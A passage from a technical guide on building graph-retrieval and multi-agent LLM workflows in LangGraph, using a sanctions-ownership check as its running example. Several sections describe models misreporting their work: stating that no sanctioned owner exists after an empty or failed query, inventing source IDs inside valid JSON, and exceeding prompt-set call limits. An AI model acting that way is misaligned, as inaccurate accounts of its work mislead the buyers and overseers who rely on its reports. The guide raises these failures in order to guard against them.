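MATCH (supplier)-[:HAS_CONTRACT]->(c:Contract)
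WHERE c.renewalDate >= $today
  AND c.renewalDate <= $today + duration({days: 90})
RETURN supplier.name, supplier.registrationNumber, owner.name,
       stake, c.id, c.renewalDate,
       [r IN relationships(path) | r.source] AS sources
```

The first line follows up to ten ownership relations from a company down to a supplier. The next conditions keep only paths where the owner is sanctioned and the ownership is in force today. The query then multiplies the shares along each path and keeps only stakes above 50%. The last part finds contracts that renew within 90 days. Because the query tests each path separately, it would miss an owner who holds 60% of a supplier through two holding companies, with 30% through each.

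Small mistakes in a query often produce an empty result instead of an error. In this graph, `OWNS` points from the owner to the company it owns. If the model reverses the arrow, the database looks for sanctioned companies that the suppliers own and finds none. A relation type that doesn't exist in the graph, such as `OWNED_BY`, can have the same effect. So can a missing start date, because Cypher treats a comparison with a missing value as unknown and drops the path.

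The harm occurs when the model reports an empty query result as "no supplier is controlled by a sanctioned company". In the trace, that sentence would follow a query that returned zero rows. To guard against this, a developer can have the program rerun an empty query with fewer conditions. If the ownership chain appears without the date conditions, the relation may have expired or its dates may be incomplete, and someone needs to check which. The program can also run the same query pattern on a known ownership chain, which would reveal a reversed arrow in the pattern.

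A query without date conditions causes the opposite error. If Cedar had sold its stake last year, the query would still return Cedar as the owner. The omission is visible in the query text, so the trace should contain the full query and the values supplied to it. Those values include today's date, which should come from the program's clock because a model may supply an outdated one.

### Letting an agent choose the next relation

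A single query works if its author knows the pattern in advance. Think-on-Graph (Sun et al., 2024) is an early method that lets the model choose each relation as it goes. According to Bommireddy and Bommireddy, the model bases its answer on the paths it finds.

An agent of this kind could start at Alder Parts GmbH in the buyer's graph and receive a list of the available relations, such as its owner, contracts and address. It picks the owner and reads "Birch Holding". It then decides whether it has enough evidence or should also look at Birch's relations. The agent doesn't need to know how long the chain is, and the list makes it less likely to request a relation type that doesn't exist.

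The agent may stop searching too early. Birch isn't on the sanctions list, so a model might conclude that Alder Parts GmbH is clear without looking up Birch's owners. The last lookup in the trace would then be the sanctions check on Birch. A rule in the program is safer than the model's judgement. It could require the agent to follow each chain until it finds a sanctioned owner, the combined stake falls to half or less, or the graph has no further owner. In the last case, the agent should say in its answer that the ownership data ended there.

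An agent can also follow the wrong relation early in its search. If it follows a link to a trade association instead of an owner, it then chooses from the association's relations, and later choices may take it still further from the owner. A model that checks only the collected evidence has no information about the branches the agent didn't explore, so the trace should record the relations the agent could have chosen as well as the one it picked.

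Graph-R1, a 2025 preprint by Luo and colleagues, trains a model to make these choices through reinforcement learning. A program scores many attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that the choices in successful attempts become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing the next action (here, a retrieval from the graph) based on what has happened so far. The training covers the process from start to finish.

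A trained policy might learn when another lookup is worthwhile without a hand-written rule. But training rewards only what the score measures, so if the score depended on the final answer alone, a lucky guess would be rewarded as much as an answer backed by a fully documented chain of ownership. The only evidence the Bommireddys list for Graph-R1 is preprint tests on graph-reasoning tasks, which is weak support for using it in a sanctions check.

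### An agent over the Swiss commercial gazette

Capozzi and Helbing's system gives an agent a mixture of these methods. The graph contains companies, people, events and name records. People connect to companies only through events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of directors, so a user can trace each connection back to a published notice. The notices date from September 2018 to September 2025.

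The system answers a question in three stages. First, a model sorts the question into one of five types, which determines the tools available. The agent then has up to four rounds to choose a tool, read the result and try again if necessary. Finally, another model call writes the answer. There are seven tools:

- a search for companies and people by approximate name
- a search of an entity's network
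- a list of an entity's events
- a text search of the notices
- a ranking of entities, for example by capital
- a count of entities by type of event
- a read-only Cypher query for requests that the other tools can't handle

Six of the tools run queries that the developers wrote in advance, so the model can't reverse the direction of a relation in them. If a lookup fails or returns nothing, the program sends the agent a fixed message that suggests a next step, such as changing the search terms or searching the text. This helps keep the agent from assuming that an empty result means the answer is "none".

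The researchers removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. The complete system scored 0.83 for correctness on the hand-compiled questions. The score fell to 0.71 without the sorting stage, and to 0.55 either when the agent had only one attempt at retrieval or when the search ignored the people and companies that a model had extracted from the text.

A second test used 300 questions that GPT-5 wrote from the graph's contents. Without the sorting stage, the share of runs with a recorded failure rose from 7% to 28%. Nearly all of the failures involved names that might belong to more than one record. This test can't reveal facts missing from the graph, because the questions were drawn from it. GPT-5 also graded the answers in both tests. Its correctness scores correlated fairly well (0.72) with human labels on a sample of 40 answers.

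Some of the system's scores are misleadingly high. A query counted as successful if a lookup returned any data. Every run on the 300 questions met this standard, but the answers contained on average 57% of the expected information. On the 60 hand-compiled questions, the agent retrieved relevant evidence in 95% of runs. In 80% of runs it also gave a substantially correct answer, while in 15% it had relevant evidence but gave a wrong or incomplete answer.

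In the test conversations, for example, the agent treated a company before and during liquidation as two connected firms, then overstated the number of connected companies in its next answer. It also gave the address of a new branch instead of the head office, because the notice contained both. A trace of either run could contain the right notice and no failed calls, so a reviewer would have to compare the answer with the notice's text to find the error.

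The graph itself also has gaps. The researchers report that 96% of the name variants they sampled were consistent with the names under which the system had grouped them. That test compares spelling, though, so it is weak evidence that the records belong to the same company. In a comparison with official company numbers, 27% of the pairs of records that the system had placed under one name had different numbers, which is the Alder Parts problem on a large scale. The system had also failed to group 58% of the pairs that shared a number.

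Extraction from the text was incomplete too. In a manual check of 120 notices, the model found only 48% of the links between an entity and its role, such as creditor or liquidator. It reads at most the first 2,000 characters of a notice, while some bankruptcy notices exceed 16,000. The network search's failure to find a connection between two companies is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

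### Why a path is not a proof

A path from Cedar Group through Birch Holding to Alder Parts GmbH shows only that the graph contains two relations that share an entity. Bommireddy and Bommireddy argue that each relation also needs a clear meaning, support from its source, and the right time and access conditions before the path can count as a chain of reasoning.

Mistakes made while building the graph carry over into the path. A model may have turned a planned purchase into "Cedar owns Birch", or the program may have merged two companies called "Birch Holding". The relation "owns" may also be too loose, since a 5% shareholder owns part of a company without controlling it.

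Dates can invalidate a path in a similar way. Suppose Cedar had sold Birch in 2024 and Birch had bought Alder Parts GmbH in 2025. Both relations would have been true at some time, but Cedar would never have controlled Alder Parts GmbH. A program therefore has to check that all the relations in a path were valid on the date in question, not just that each was valid at some time.

A path also omits evidence against the conclusion. For example, a shareholder agreement might give another investor control of Birch despite Cedar's 60% stake, but a search for ownership relations wouldn't find the agreement. This makes no difference under the buyer's definition of control, which counts only the size of the stake, but it could change the answer if the definition were based on voting rights.

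Fixed code can compare the dates, registration numbers and shares along a path, but a person or another model call must still check that the source sentences support the relations. The system should return those sentences with the path, leaving out any that the buyer has no permission to read. If a missing sentence is the only support for a relation, the system should report the chain as unconfirmed.

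## Dividing the task and writing the prompts

The buyer's question requires several lookups, some arithmetic and a check of the source sentences. A developer has to decide how much of that work to put in one model call, and whether code or the model sets the order of the steps. Five arrangements are common.

| Form | How it works | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain | Code runs the same calls in the same order every time | Only the content of each result |
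| Least-to-most prompting | The model lists simpler sub-questions, then answers them in turn, with earlier answers added to each new prompt | The sub-questions and their order, before it answers any |
| Plan then execute | One call writes a plan and later calls carry it out | The plan, usually before any retrieval |
| ReAct loop | The model picks an action, reads the result and picks the next | Every action, and when to stop |
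| Parallel sub-calls | Each sub-question lists the results it needs, and the program starts it once they are ready | The sub-questions and their dependencies, unless a developer wrote them |

### What reasoning models have changed

Least-to-most prompting and ReAct date from 2022, when a model often answered immediately unless the prompt showed it how to work through a problem. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can split a question within a single call.

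Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested whether splitting a task outside the model still helps when single-agent and multi-agent systems may do the same amount of reasoning. They gave each system the same budget of thinking tokens, which covers intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. The single-agent system spent the whole budget in one call. In the main multi-agent system, a planner divided the question into ordered steps, each step got an equal share of the budget, and each passed a written result to the next. Other systems ran subtasks in parallel, had agents debate, or chose among several independent answers.

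With a budget of 500 tokens, the single call answered 39.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly on average, the planner's chain 37.6% and the parallel subtasks 34.2%. With 100 tokens, the planner's chain was ahead, by 36.4% to 29.0%, but that budget leaves almost no room for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on one of the two question sets, where it scored 60% in a single call and 66% with the planner at 500 tokens. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini tends to stop reasoning well before it reaches the requested budget, so several short calls may get more reasoning out of it than one long call.

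They also give a theoretical reason to expect this result. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single call can read, and M the messages that a divided system computes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C contains about Y. Rewriting evidence as a message can lose information, such as the size of Cedar's stake in Birch, but cannot add any.

The argument assumes that the model makes full use of C. Models often overlook details in long or cluttered prompts, and Tran and Kiela accept that a divided system can then do better by filtering the material. The inequality also compares messages only with the context that produced them. A sub-call that opens an unread register extract adds information that was not in C. The result is therefore a better argument against splitting reasoning than against splitting retrieval.

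Least-to-most prompting has lost most of its purpose, because a reasoning model can make its own list of subproblems. ReAct's written thoughts are less necessary too. The Claude research feature described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) uses a built-in thinking mode to assess each tool result. The loop of tool calls is still needed, because the model can't find out what a register contains by reasoning alone. Written plans also remain useful in long runs. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan outside the prompt, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.

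Better reasoning matters less for the other two forms. A fixed chain guarantees that the sanctions check runs, even when the model would have skipped it. Parallel calls save time, and Anthropic reports savings of up to 90% on complex research questions.

### GraphSearch, a complete workflow

*GRAPHSEARCH* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these forms in one system. GraphSearch runs on top of an existing graph index, such as LightRAG's, and has six modules, each with its own prompt.

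1. Query decomposition splits the question into small sub-questions, each about a single entity, relation or piece of context.
2. Context refinement filters what the search returns for a sub-question and keeps the most relevant entities, relations and passages.
3. Query grounding fills in the gaps in later sub-questions with the answers to earlier ones, so that the next search has a real name to work with.
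4. Logic drafting arranges the sub-questions, evidence and partial answers into a chain of reasoning, which can expose a missing link.
5. Evidence verification checks the chain for support and contradictions, and returns "accept" or "reject".
6. Query expansion writes extra sub-questions for the missing evidence after a rejection.

The decomposition happens twice. One version consists of ordinary questions, for searching text. The other consists of relations with placeholders, for searching the graph. In the paper's worked case, the user wants to know which of two universities has won more national championships. The question identifies one of them only as the university featuring Fort Hill. The relational version starts like this:

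```text
(Fort Hill, is featured in, Entity#1)
(Entity#1, number of national championships, Entity#2)
```

When the first search finds that Fort Hill is on the campus of Clemson University, query grounding replaces Entity#1 with "Clemson University" and the second search can start. LightRAG alone, given the whole question, returned Fort Hill High School in Maryland, and the model responded that it could not answer. This is the same problem as with Alder Parts, and the narrow sub-question resolved it here because it kept the word "university" next to "Fort Hill".

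Yang and colleagues added the modules in stages to see what each contributed. On one set of multi-hop questions, 64.0% of responses contained the right answer with a single search. Decomposition and refinement raised this share to 76.3%, and grounding raised it to 81.7%. Logic drafting made almost no difference (81.3%), and verification with expansion raised it to 83.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking smaller questions and filling in their gaps. The complete workflow also makes many more model calls than the single search, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of good design from that of extra computation.

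GraphSearch retrieves less of the needed evidence in its first round than the simpler LightRAG does, because each sub-question is so narrow. It catches up in later rounds, so too strict a limit on rounds could make it perform worse than LightRAG. Expansion also only adds evidence. None of the six modules retracts an earlier answer, so if grounding had filled in the wrong Fort Hill, the verification call would have had to detect the error.

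### Dividing the buyer's question

The buyer's question divides into a few sub-questions, some of which code can answer without a model.

| Sub-question | Needs | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers: which companies does the firm buy from, by registration number? | Nothing | Database query |
| Sanctions: which companies are under sanctions today? | Nothing | Imported list |
| Ownership: who owns each supplier, directly or indirectly, and with what share? | Suppliers | Model with a lookup tool |
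| Control: which suppliers does a sanctioned company control, with a combined stake above 50%? | Sanctions, ownership | Code |
| Renewals: which of those suppliers' contracts renew within 90 days of today? | Control | Database query |
| Invoices: which unpaid invoices belong to those suppliers' accounts? | Control | Model with an account lookup |

```text
suppliers -----> ownership --+
                             +--> control --+--> renewals --> answer
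sanctions -------------------+              |

+--> invoices --> proposed hold
```

The program can run the supplier query and fetch the sanctions list at the same time. It can also search for the owners of Alder Parts GmbH and Alder Parts Ltd in parallel, because neither search needs the other's result. Within one ownership chain, each lookup has to wait for the previous one, since the program can't look up Birch Holding's owners before it finds Birch Holding. The program could fetch renewal dates early for every supplier, which would save time but open many irrelevant contracts.

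In the run described at the start, the sanctions check ran after each ownership lookup. Collecting the full chain of owners before checking is slower when the first owner is under sanctions, but it prevents the model from ending the search too early at Birch.

### Writing the prompt for each call

"Strategic prompting" has no agreed meaning. Here it means specifying each call as one would a function, with its role, its inputs, the form of its output, when it should stop, and what it should return if it finds nothing. The role separates this call's work from the next one's. It doesn't have to be a persona, and Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, calls prompts such as "you're a senior software engineer" gimmicky. In *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), he recommends attention to context, the information the model has when it acts.

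Anthropic adopted such specifications after shorter instructions failed. When its lead agent gave an instruction such as to research the semiconductor shortage, one agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent now states an objective, an output format, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the task. The system also sometimes started 50 agents for a simple question, so the prompts now set the amount of effort. A simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, and a direct comparison gets two to four agents with 10 to 15 calls each.

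A weak prompt for the ownership sub-question might read:

```text
You are a senior expert in corporate ownership.
Find out who owns Alder Parts and whether they are under sanctions.
```

"Alder Parts" fits two suppliers, and the prompt gives no date. "Who owns" invites the model to stop at the first owner. The model also has to judge sanctions, which code can check more reliably, and it has no acceptable way to report that it found nothing. A repaired version could look like this, with the program filling in the braces:

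```text
TASK
List the direct and indirect owners of one supplier on one date.
Do not check sanctions or calculate control, because a later step does both.
```

INPUT
company_id: {register and registration number of Alder Parts GmbH}
as_of: {today's date, from the program's clock}
original_question: {the buyer's question, for background only}

TOOL
get_owners(company_id, as_of) returns each direct owner's company_id,
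name, share, validity dates and source_id.

METHOD
Call get_owners for the supplier, then for every owner it returns.
Identify companies by company_id, never by name.
Look up each company only once.
Stop when no company is left to look up, or after 20 calls.

OUTPUT (JSON)
status: "found", "not_found" or "error"
relations: list of {owner_id, owned_id, share, valid_from, valid_to, source_id}
open_ends: list of {company_id, reason}
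  reason: "no_owner_on_file", "call_limit" or "lookup_failed"

If get_owners returns no owner for the supplier, set status to "not_found".
If that first call fails, set status to "error".
Copy every value from a tool result. Use null for a missing value.
Do not fill gaps from memory.
```

For Alder Parts GmbH, a correct reply lists two relations, from Birch to Alder with a share of 1.0 and from Cedar to Birch with a share of 0.6, and one open end, Cedar, which has no owner on file. Open ends matter most when the search finds nothing suspicious. If a chain ended at the call limit, the buyer should know that the check is incomplete, because one more lookup might have found a sanctioned owner.

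An output schema controls the format of a reply but does not ensure that its contents are true. A model can return valid JSON with an invented source, so the program should check that each `source_id` and share appears in a tool result. The program should also count the calls itself, because the model may exceed the limit given in the prompt.

If every ownership relation is already in the graph, a fixed query can replace this call. A model is useful when some owners appear only in annual reports. The model would then need a tool for searching documents, and its prompt would need a rule for handling conflicting sources.

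General advice to think harder helps less reliably. Tran and Kiela told models to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering. This helped the Gemini models on most tests, but the open models often did better without it, so a team has to test such wording on its own model and questions. Anthropic began with about 20 test queries, which was enough early on, when one change to a prompt could raise the success rate from 30% to 80%.

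### How a division goes wrong

A sub-question can lose a condition from the original question. The prompt in Gautam's *Create a Neo4j GraphRAG workflow using LangChain and LangGraph* always asks for exactly two sub-queries. GPT-3.5 Turbo split a request for articles about oxidative stress and the title of the most relevant one into "Find articles related to oxidative stress" and "Return the title of the most relevant article". The second no longer mentions the topic. The program still worked because it saved the articles from the first search in the state and included their identifiers in the second prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but the mistake came partly from the fixed number of sub-queries, which a newer model would also have to follow.

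In the buyer's case, the sub-question "Which contracts does Alder Parts GmbH have?" omits the 90-day condition, so the answer would be accurate but too long. Sending the original question with every sub-question makes such omissions easier to notice, and putting the dates in a separate field lets code check them.

A wrong early answer can also misdirect every later step, as when a search for "Alder Parts" starts from the wrong supplier. GraphSearch's query grounding carries this risk because it puts a tentative answer into the next question. A call should therefore pass on all plausible candidates, with their registration numbers, until there is evidence to tell them apart. Later calls also need a way to report that an input looks wrong.

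Subtasks sometimes produce results that are acceptable individually but don't fit together. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines two agents building a copy of Flappy Bird. One makes a background in the style of Super Mario, and the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Even if both agents receive the full task, they may choose clashing visual styles because each makes small decisions that the other can't see. In the buyer's case, one call might count a 25% stake as control while another requires more than half. Or the ownership call might return company names when the contract call needs account numbers. The system should therefore put shared definitions and identifiers in the state before it divides the task.

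Failures are harder to notice when nobody revises the plan. Suppose the plan is to find each supplier's owner, compare the owners with the sanctions list and report the matches. For Alder Parts GmbH, the system finds the owner, Birch Holding, and no match on the list. It never checks who owns Birch Holding, and the answer doesn't show that this step was missing. The developer can specify which results must trigger a revision, such as an owner that is itself a company, an empty result or two records with the same name, since a general instruction to revise when necessary depends on the model detecting a problem it has just missed.

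Some tasks are better left undivided. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a test based on Minecraft. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting the item. A group of agents assigned the recipe to one member, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although everyone could already see the inventory and only the crafting needed to be done separately.

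### One agent or several

A multi-agent system has two or more agents, each with its own prompt and record of what it has read. Anthropic and Cognition published opposing advice about such systems a day apart in June 2025.

In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent divides the question, starts other agents that search in parallel, and combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 for the searches, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system succeeded by dividing the companies among its agents, while the single agent searched them one at a time and failed.

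Anthropic also reports that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. On a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic presents this as a reason to use several agents, since separate prompts let a system use more tokens than one agent could. But some or all of the 90.2% may therefore come from the extra tokens. Anthropic advises against using several agents where they must share all their context or depend heavily on one another, which it says includes most coding.

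Yan advised using a single agent by default. He argued that agents that share only short messages misunderstand each other, and that agents that work in parallel make conflicting decisions. He recommended giving each agent the full record of earlier work, which is easiest when there is only one agent. For very long tasks, he suggested using a separate model to condense the history, but warned that this is hard to get right.

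Ten months later, Yan had partly changed his view. He still considers networks of freely negotiating agents mostly a distraction, but Cognition now uses several agents, with only one making changes and the others contributing information or criticism. A second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best with no record of how the first agent reached its result, which is in tension with the earlier advice to share everything. According to Yan, a model makes better use of a short prompt, and a reviewer without the instructions is freer to question them. These are Cognition's figures for its own product, and the post doesn't report a false-alarm rate.

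Neither company compared the designs under equal conditions. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to, using the same tools and prompts and matched computing budgets. The 2026 revision of their paper covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested a single agent and four multi-agent designs. In the independent design, agents worked alone and the program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In the decentralised design, agents debated. The hybrid design combined a lead agent with some direct discussion between agents.

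| Task (benchmark) | Single agent's success | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
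| Minecraft planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, averaged over models. The average change across all six benchmarks is −0.3%, but results vary greatly between benchmarks. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news. In the planning task, each move depends on the one before, and messages between agents use up the budget for reasoning about each move. The centralised design took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for the single agent.

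Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The figure comes from a regression. Apart from a small term for duplicated work, the part of the predicted score that depends on the number of agents n is

(0.040 − 0.236 · P) · log(1 + n)

where P is the single agent's score and all variables are standardised. The bracket reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%. But the 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could easily be zero or negative. The 0.236 also lost its statistical significance when the researchers corrected for testing many terms, and again when they allowed for having only six benchmarks. The office tasks are an exception to the rule as well, because the decentralised design improved on a single agent that was already at 62.9%. The threshold is a reason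 to measure a single agent first, and not much more.

The paper reports that independent agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times, but these figures are estimates, made from the traces, of the extra work caused by poor coordination. The difference in failed tasks was much smaller. Independent agents failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Having a lead agent did reduce one fault that matters to the buyer, which is failing to use facts already established. This happened in 8.3% of cases under the centralised design, against 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline.

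Later tests mostly favour fewer agents. Tran and Kiela's comparison is one example, though it tested reasoning, not tool use. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a multi-agent system's performance with far fewer tokens. The agent chooses skills less well when they are too alike, and this matters more than how many there are. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked and then dropped sharply as agents were added, while accuracy on knowledge questions was less affected. Small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did worse with each added agent. The larger models in that test, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, are from 2024, and those in the other two comparisons that name their models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact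 points at which performance drops may differ for newer models.

In the buyer's task, different suppliers can be checked independently, but each ownership chain must be followed in order. One agent that requests several lookups at once can handle this, and separate agents are worth adding only if the documents for hundreds of suppliers no longer fit in one prompt. A second model call could still review the result, given only the relations and source sentences. In any of these designs, a single step should propose the payment holds. Otherwise, two agents that each found "Alder Parts" on an invoice could look up different companies and put both on hold.

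## Running the calls in LangGraph

Once a developer has divided the buyer's question, a program has to start each call when its inputs are ready and pass the results on. LangGraph does this with ordinary functions and a shared state. The details here apply to version 1.2, which was released on 12 May 2026 according to LangChain's *Changelog* (2026). The latest release in that series is LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026), from 20 November.

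### State, steps and transitions

A developer first defines the state, giving each field a name and a type. A step is a function that reads the state and returns new values for some of the fields. As LangChain's *Graph API* explains, a new value normally replaces the old one, but a developer can attach a reducer to a field, which is a function that combines the current value with the update. If the reducer is addition, a list returned by a step is appended to the list already in the state.

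In the usual form of state definition, Python doesn't check the types during a run. LangGraph also accepts forms whose types are checked, but these are slower. Even with checking, a company name and a registration number are both text, so "Alder Parts" would pass as a registration number unless the developer also specifies the number's format.

A fixed transition always leads to the same next step. A conditional transition calls a function that reads the state and returns the name of the next step, or the names of several steps to run in parallel. The function can also return `Send` objects, each of which starts a step with its own input. The buyer's system needs `Send` because the number of ownership searches depends on the number of suppliers.

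The program below takes the buyer's question as far as the control check. It omits the imports and the functions that query databases or call the model. `add_node` adds a step, and `add_edge` adds a fixed transition.

```python
class State(TypedDict):
    today: str
    suppliers: list[str]
    sanctioned: list[str]
    relations: Annotated[list[dict], operator.add]
    controlled: list[str]

def get_suppliers(state):
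    return {"suppliers": query_suppliers()}

def get_sanctions(state):
    return {"sanctioned": read_sanctions_list(state["today"])}

def find_owners(task):
    return {"relations": ask_for_owners(task["supplier"], task["today"])}

def check_control(state):
    return {"controlled": controlled_suppliers(state)}

def one_search_each(state):
    return [Send("find_owners", {"supplier": s, "today": state["today"]})
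            for s in state["suppliers"]]

builder = StateGraph(State)
for step in (get_suppliers, get_sanctions, find_owners, check_control):
    builder.add_node(step)
builder.add_edge(START, "get_suppliers")
builder.add_edge(START, "get_sanctions")
builder.add_conditional_edges("get_suppliers", one_search_each, ["find_owners"])
builder.add_edge("find_owners", "check_control")
builder.add_edge("check_control", END)
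graph = builder.compile(checkpointer=checkpointer)
```

### Three rounds of the buyer's question

LangGraph runs a program in rounds, which its documentation calls super-steps. The scheme comes from Pregel, Google's system for computing over large graphs. In each round, all ready steps run in parallel, and each reads the state as it was when the round began. When the last of them finishes, LangGraph applies their updates. Any step that has received input through a transition runs in the next round, and the run ends when no steps are left to run.

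The table shows the state after each round, with company names in place of registration numbers.

| Field | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `suppliers` | Empty | Alder Parts GmbH, Alder Parts Ltd | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `sanctioned` | Empty | Cedar Group | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `relations` | Empty | Empty | Birch owns 100% of Alder Parts GmbH; Cedar owns 60% of Birch | Unchanged |
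| `controlled` | Empty | Empty | Empty | Alder Parts GmbH |

In round 1, the program fetches the suppliers and the sanctions list at the same time. The conditional transition then starts `find_owners` once for each supplier, so both searches run in round 2, and the reducer joins their results. In round 3, `check_control` multiplies the stakes and finds that Cedar's 60% is above the threshold. Round 3 can't begin until both searches finish, so one slow search delays the whole run.

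The sanctions step has no outgoing transition, although the control check needs its result. It would be natural but wrong to add one, because a step becomes active as soon as input arrives on any of its transitions. `check_control` would then run in round 2, alongside the ownership searches, and again in round 3. The first run would find no relations and therefore no controlled supplier. The second would correct the field, but by then a later step might already have sent the buyer an answer.

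An empty supplier list also ends the run early, because the conditional transition starts no searches. The run then stops after round 1 without an error or a control check. The program should treat a missing `controlled` field as an unfinished check, since an empty `controlled` list means the check ran and found nothing.

### Fields that lose or repeat data

LangGraph prevents one kind of overwriting. If `relations` had no reducer and both ownership searches supplied a value for it in round 2, LangGraph would stop the run with an error. LangChain's *INVALID CONCURRENT GRAPH UPDATE* explains that this happens because LangGraph has no rule for choosing between the values.

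LangGraph has no such protection between rounds. Suppose the field has no reducer, and the program looks up Alder's owner in one round and Birch's in a later one. The later step returns only the relation between Cedar and Birch, which replaces the one between Birch and Alder Parts GmbH. This breaks the ownership chain even though both lookups succeeded.

Appending, by contrast, adds the same relation to the list twice if a loop repeats a search, and code that adds up an owner's stakes could then count 30% as 60%. A better reducer for ownership would keep one copy of each relation, identified by the two companies, the validity dates and the source.

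A field with an appending reducer is also awkward to clear. Returning an empty list leaves the old contents in place, so an error from a first attempt can still be in the state after the second attempt succeeds. LangGraph's `Overwrite` option replaces the whole value.

### Checkpoints and threads

If a developer compiles a program with a checkpointer, LangGraph uses it to save a checkpoint of the program's progress to memory or a database after every round. In LangChain's *Checkpointers*, a program with two steps in sequence produces four checkpoints: one before the input, one after it, and one after each step. The buyer's three rounds would therefore produce five.

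LangGraph groups checkpoints by thread ID, which the program supplies when it starts or resumes a run. A run with a new ID starts with an empty state. If the program reuses an old ID for a new question, the list still contains the relations from the previous question, some of which may be out of date. Each of the buyer's investigations should therefore have its own ID.

LangGraph also saves the result of each parallel step as it finishes. If the search for Alder Parts Ltd's owners fails and the other search succeeds, resuming the run repeats only the failed one.

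Three durability settings control when LangGraph writes checkpoints.

| Setting | When LangGraph saves | What a crash can lose |
|---|---|---|
| `exit` | When the run ends, fails or pauses | All progress since the run last started |
| `async` | While the next round runs | Possibly the latest checkpoint |
| `sync` | Before the next round starts | The round in progress |

The buyer's system should use `sync`, at least for runs that can place holds, because the delay it adds is small compared with a model call. It also needs a checkpointer backed by a database, because a request for approval may have to wait for days. LangGraph's in-memory checkpointer is for experiments and loses every checkpoint when the process stops.

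By default, every checkpoint contains the full value of every field, so a growing message history takes up far more space than its length suggests. If the history grows by s kilobytes in each of n rounds, the saved copies add up to

s · n(n + 1) / 2

kilobytes. With 2 kilobytes a round and 500 rounds, a history of 1 megabyte takes up about 250 megabytes. Version 1.2 introduced `DeltaChannel`, still in beta, which saves only the additions and an occasional full copy.

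This saves storage but does not shorten the model's prompt. Deep Agents, LangChain's ready-made agent, condenses the history for the model and keeps the full version in the state, according to the LangChain release notes. For the buyer's question, it is safer to keep ownership relations, including Cedar's 60%, in their own field and give each call only the fields it needs.

### Retries, fallbacks and loops

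LangChain's *Fault tolerance* describes three ways to handle a step that fails. A retry policy runs the step again, a timeout limits how long each attempt can take, and an error handler takes over when the retries run out. In one LangChain example, a model call gets up to four attempts of 30 seconds each, and an attempt ends early after five seconds without progress. Timeouts and error handlers exist only in the Python version, and timeouts work only for steps written as asynchronous functions.

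Retries suit temporary faults. By default, LangGraph retries a request made with common web libraries if the server reports an error on its side, but not if the server rejects the request. It also retries after a timeout, which is risky for a payment hold because the payment service may have placed the hold but replied too late. LangGraph discards any state updates from that attempt, but it can't undo the hold, and the next attempt may place another.

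An error handler can send the run to a different step, which can easily hide a failure. Suppose the ownership search fails four times and the handler continues to the control check. The check finds no relations, and the buyer reads that no supplier is controlled by a sanctioned company. The handler should record the failed lookup in the state, and the answer step should report the check as incomplete if any failure is recorded.

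A loop needs a way to stop even if it never completes its task. If two companies own shares in each other, a program that follows owners until none are left will never stop. LangGraph limits the number of rounds, but the default limit has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4. At five seconds a round, a faulty loop would run for almost 14 hours before LangGraph raised an error.

A developer can set a lower limit, such as 50 rounds, for each run. But this doesn't cap the cost, because a round counts once whether it makes one model call or a hundred. So the ownership search still needs its own call limit and the rule against looking up a company twice. A Python program can check how many rounds remain and return an incomplete answer before it reaches the limit.

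### A payment hold placed twice

A step starts an interrupt by calling `interrupt` with a question. LangGraph then saves the state and waits, indefinitely if necessary. To resume, the program passes in the answer with the same thread ID, and `interrupt` returns that answer.

LangGraph does not continue from the line where it paused, though. It runs the whole step again from the start, as LangChain warns in its guide to interrupts, so any action before the pause happens again. Suppose a developer wants to stop payments at once and let a person decide whether the hold should stay:

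```python
def hold_step(state):
    hold = payments.place_hold(state["account"])
    keep = interrupt({"question": "Keep this hold?", "hold": hold})
    if not keep:
        payments.lift_hold(hold)
    return {"hold_kept": keep}
```

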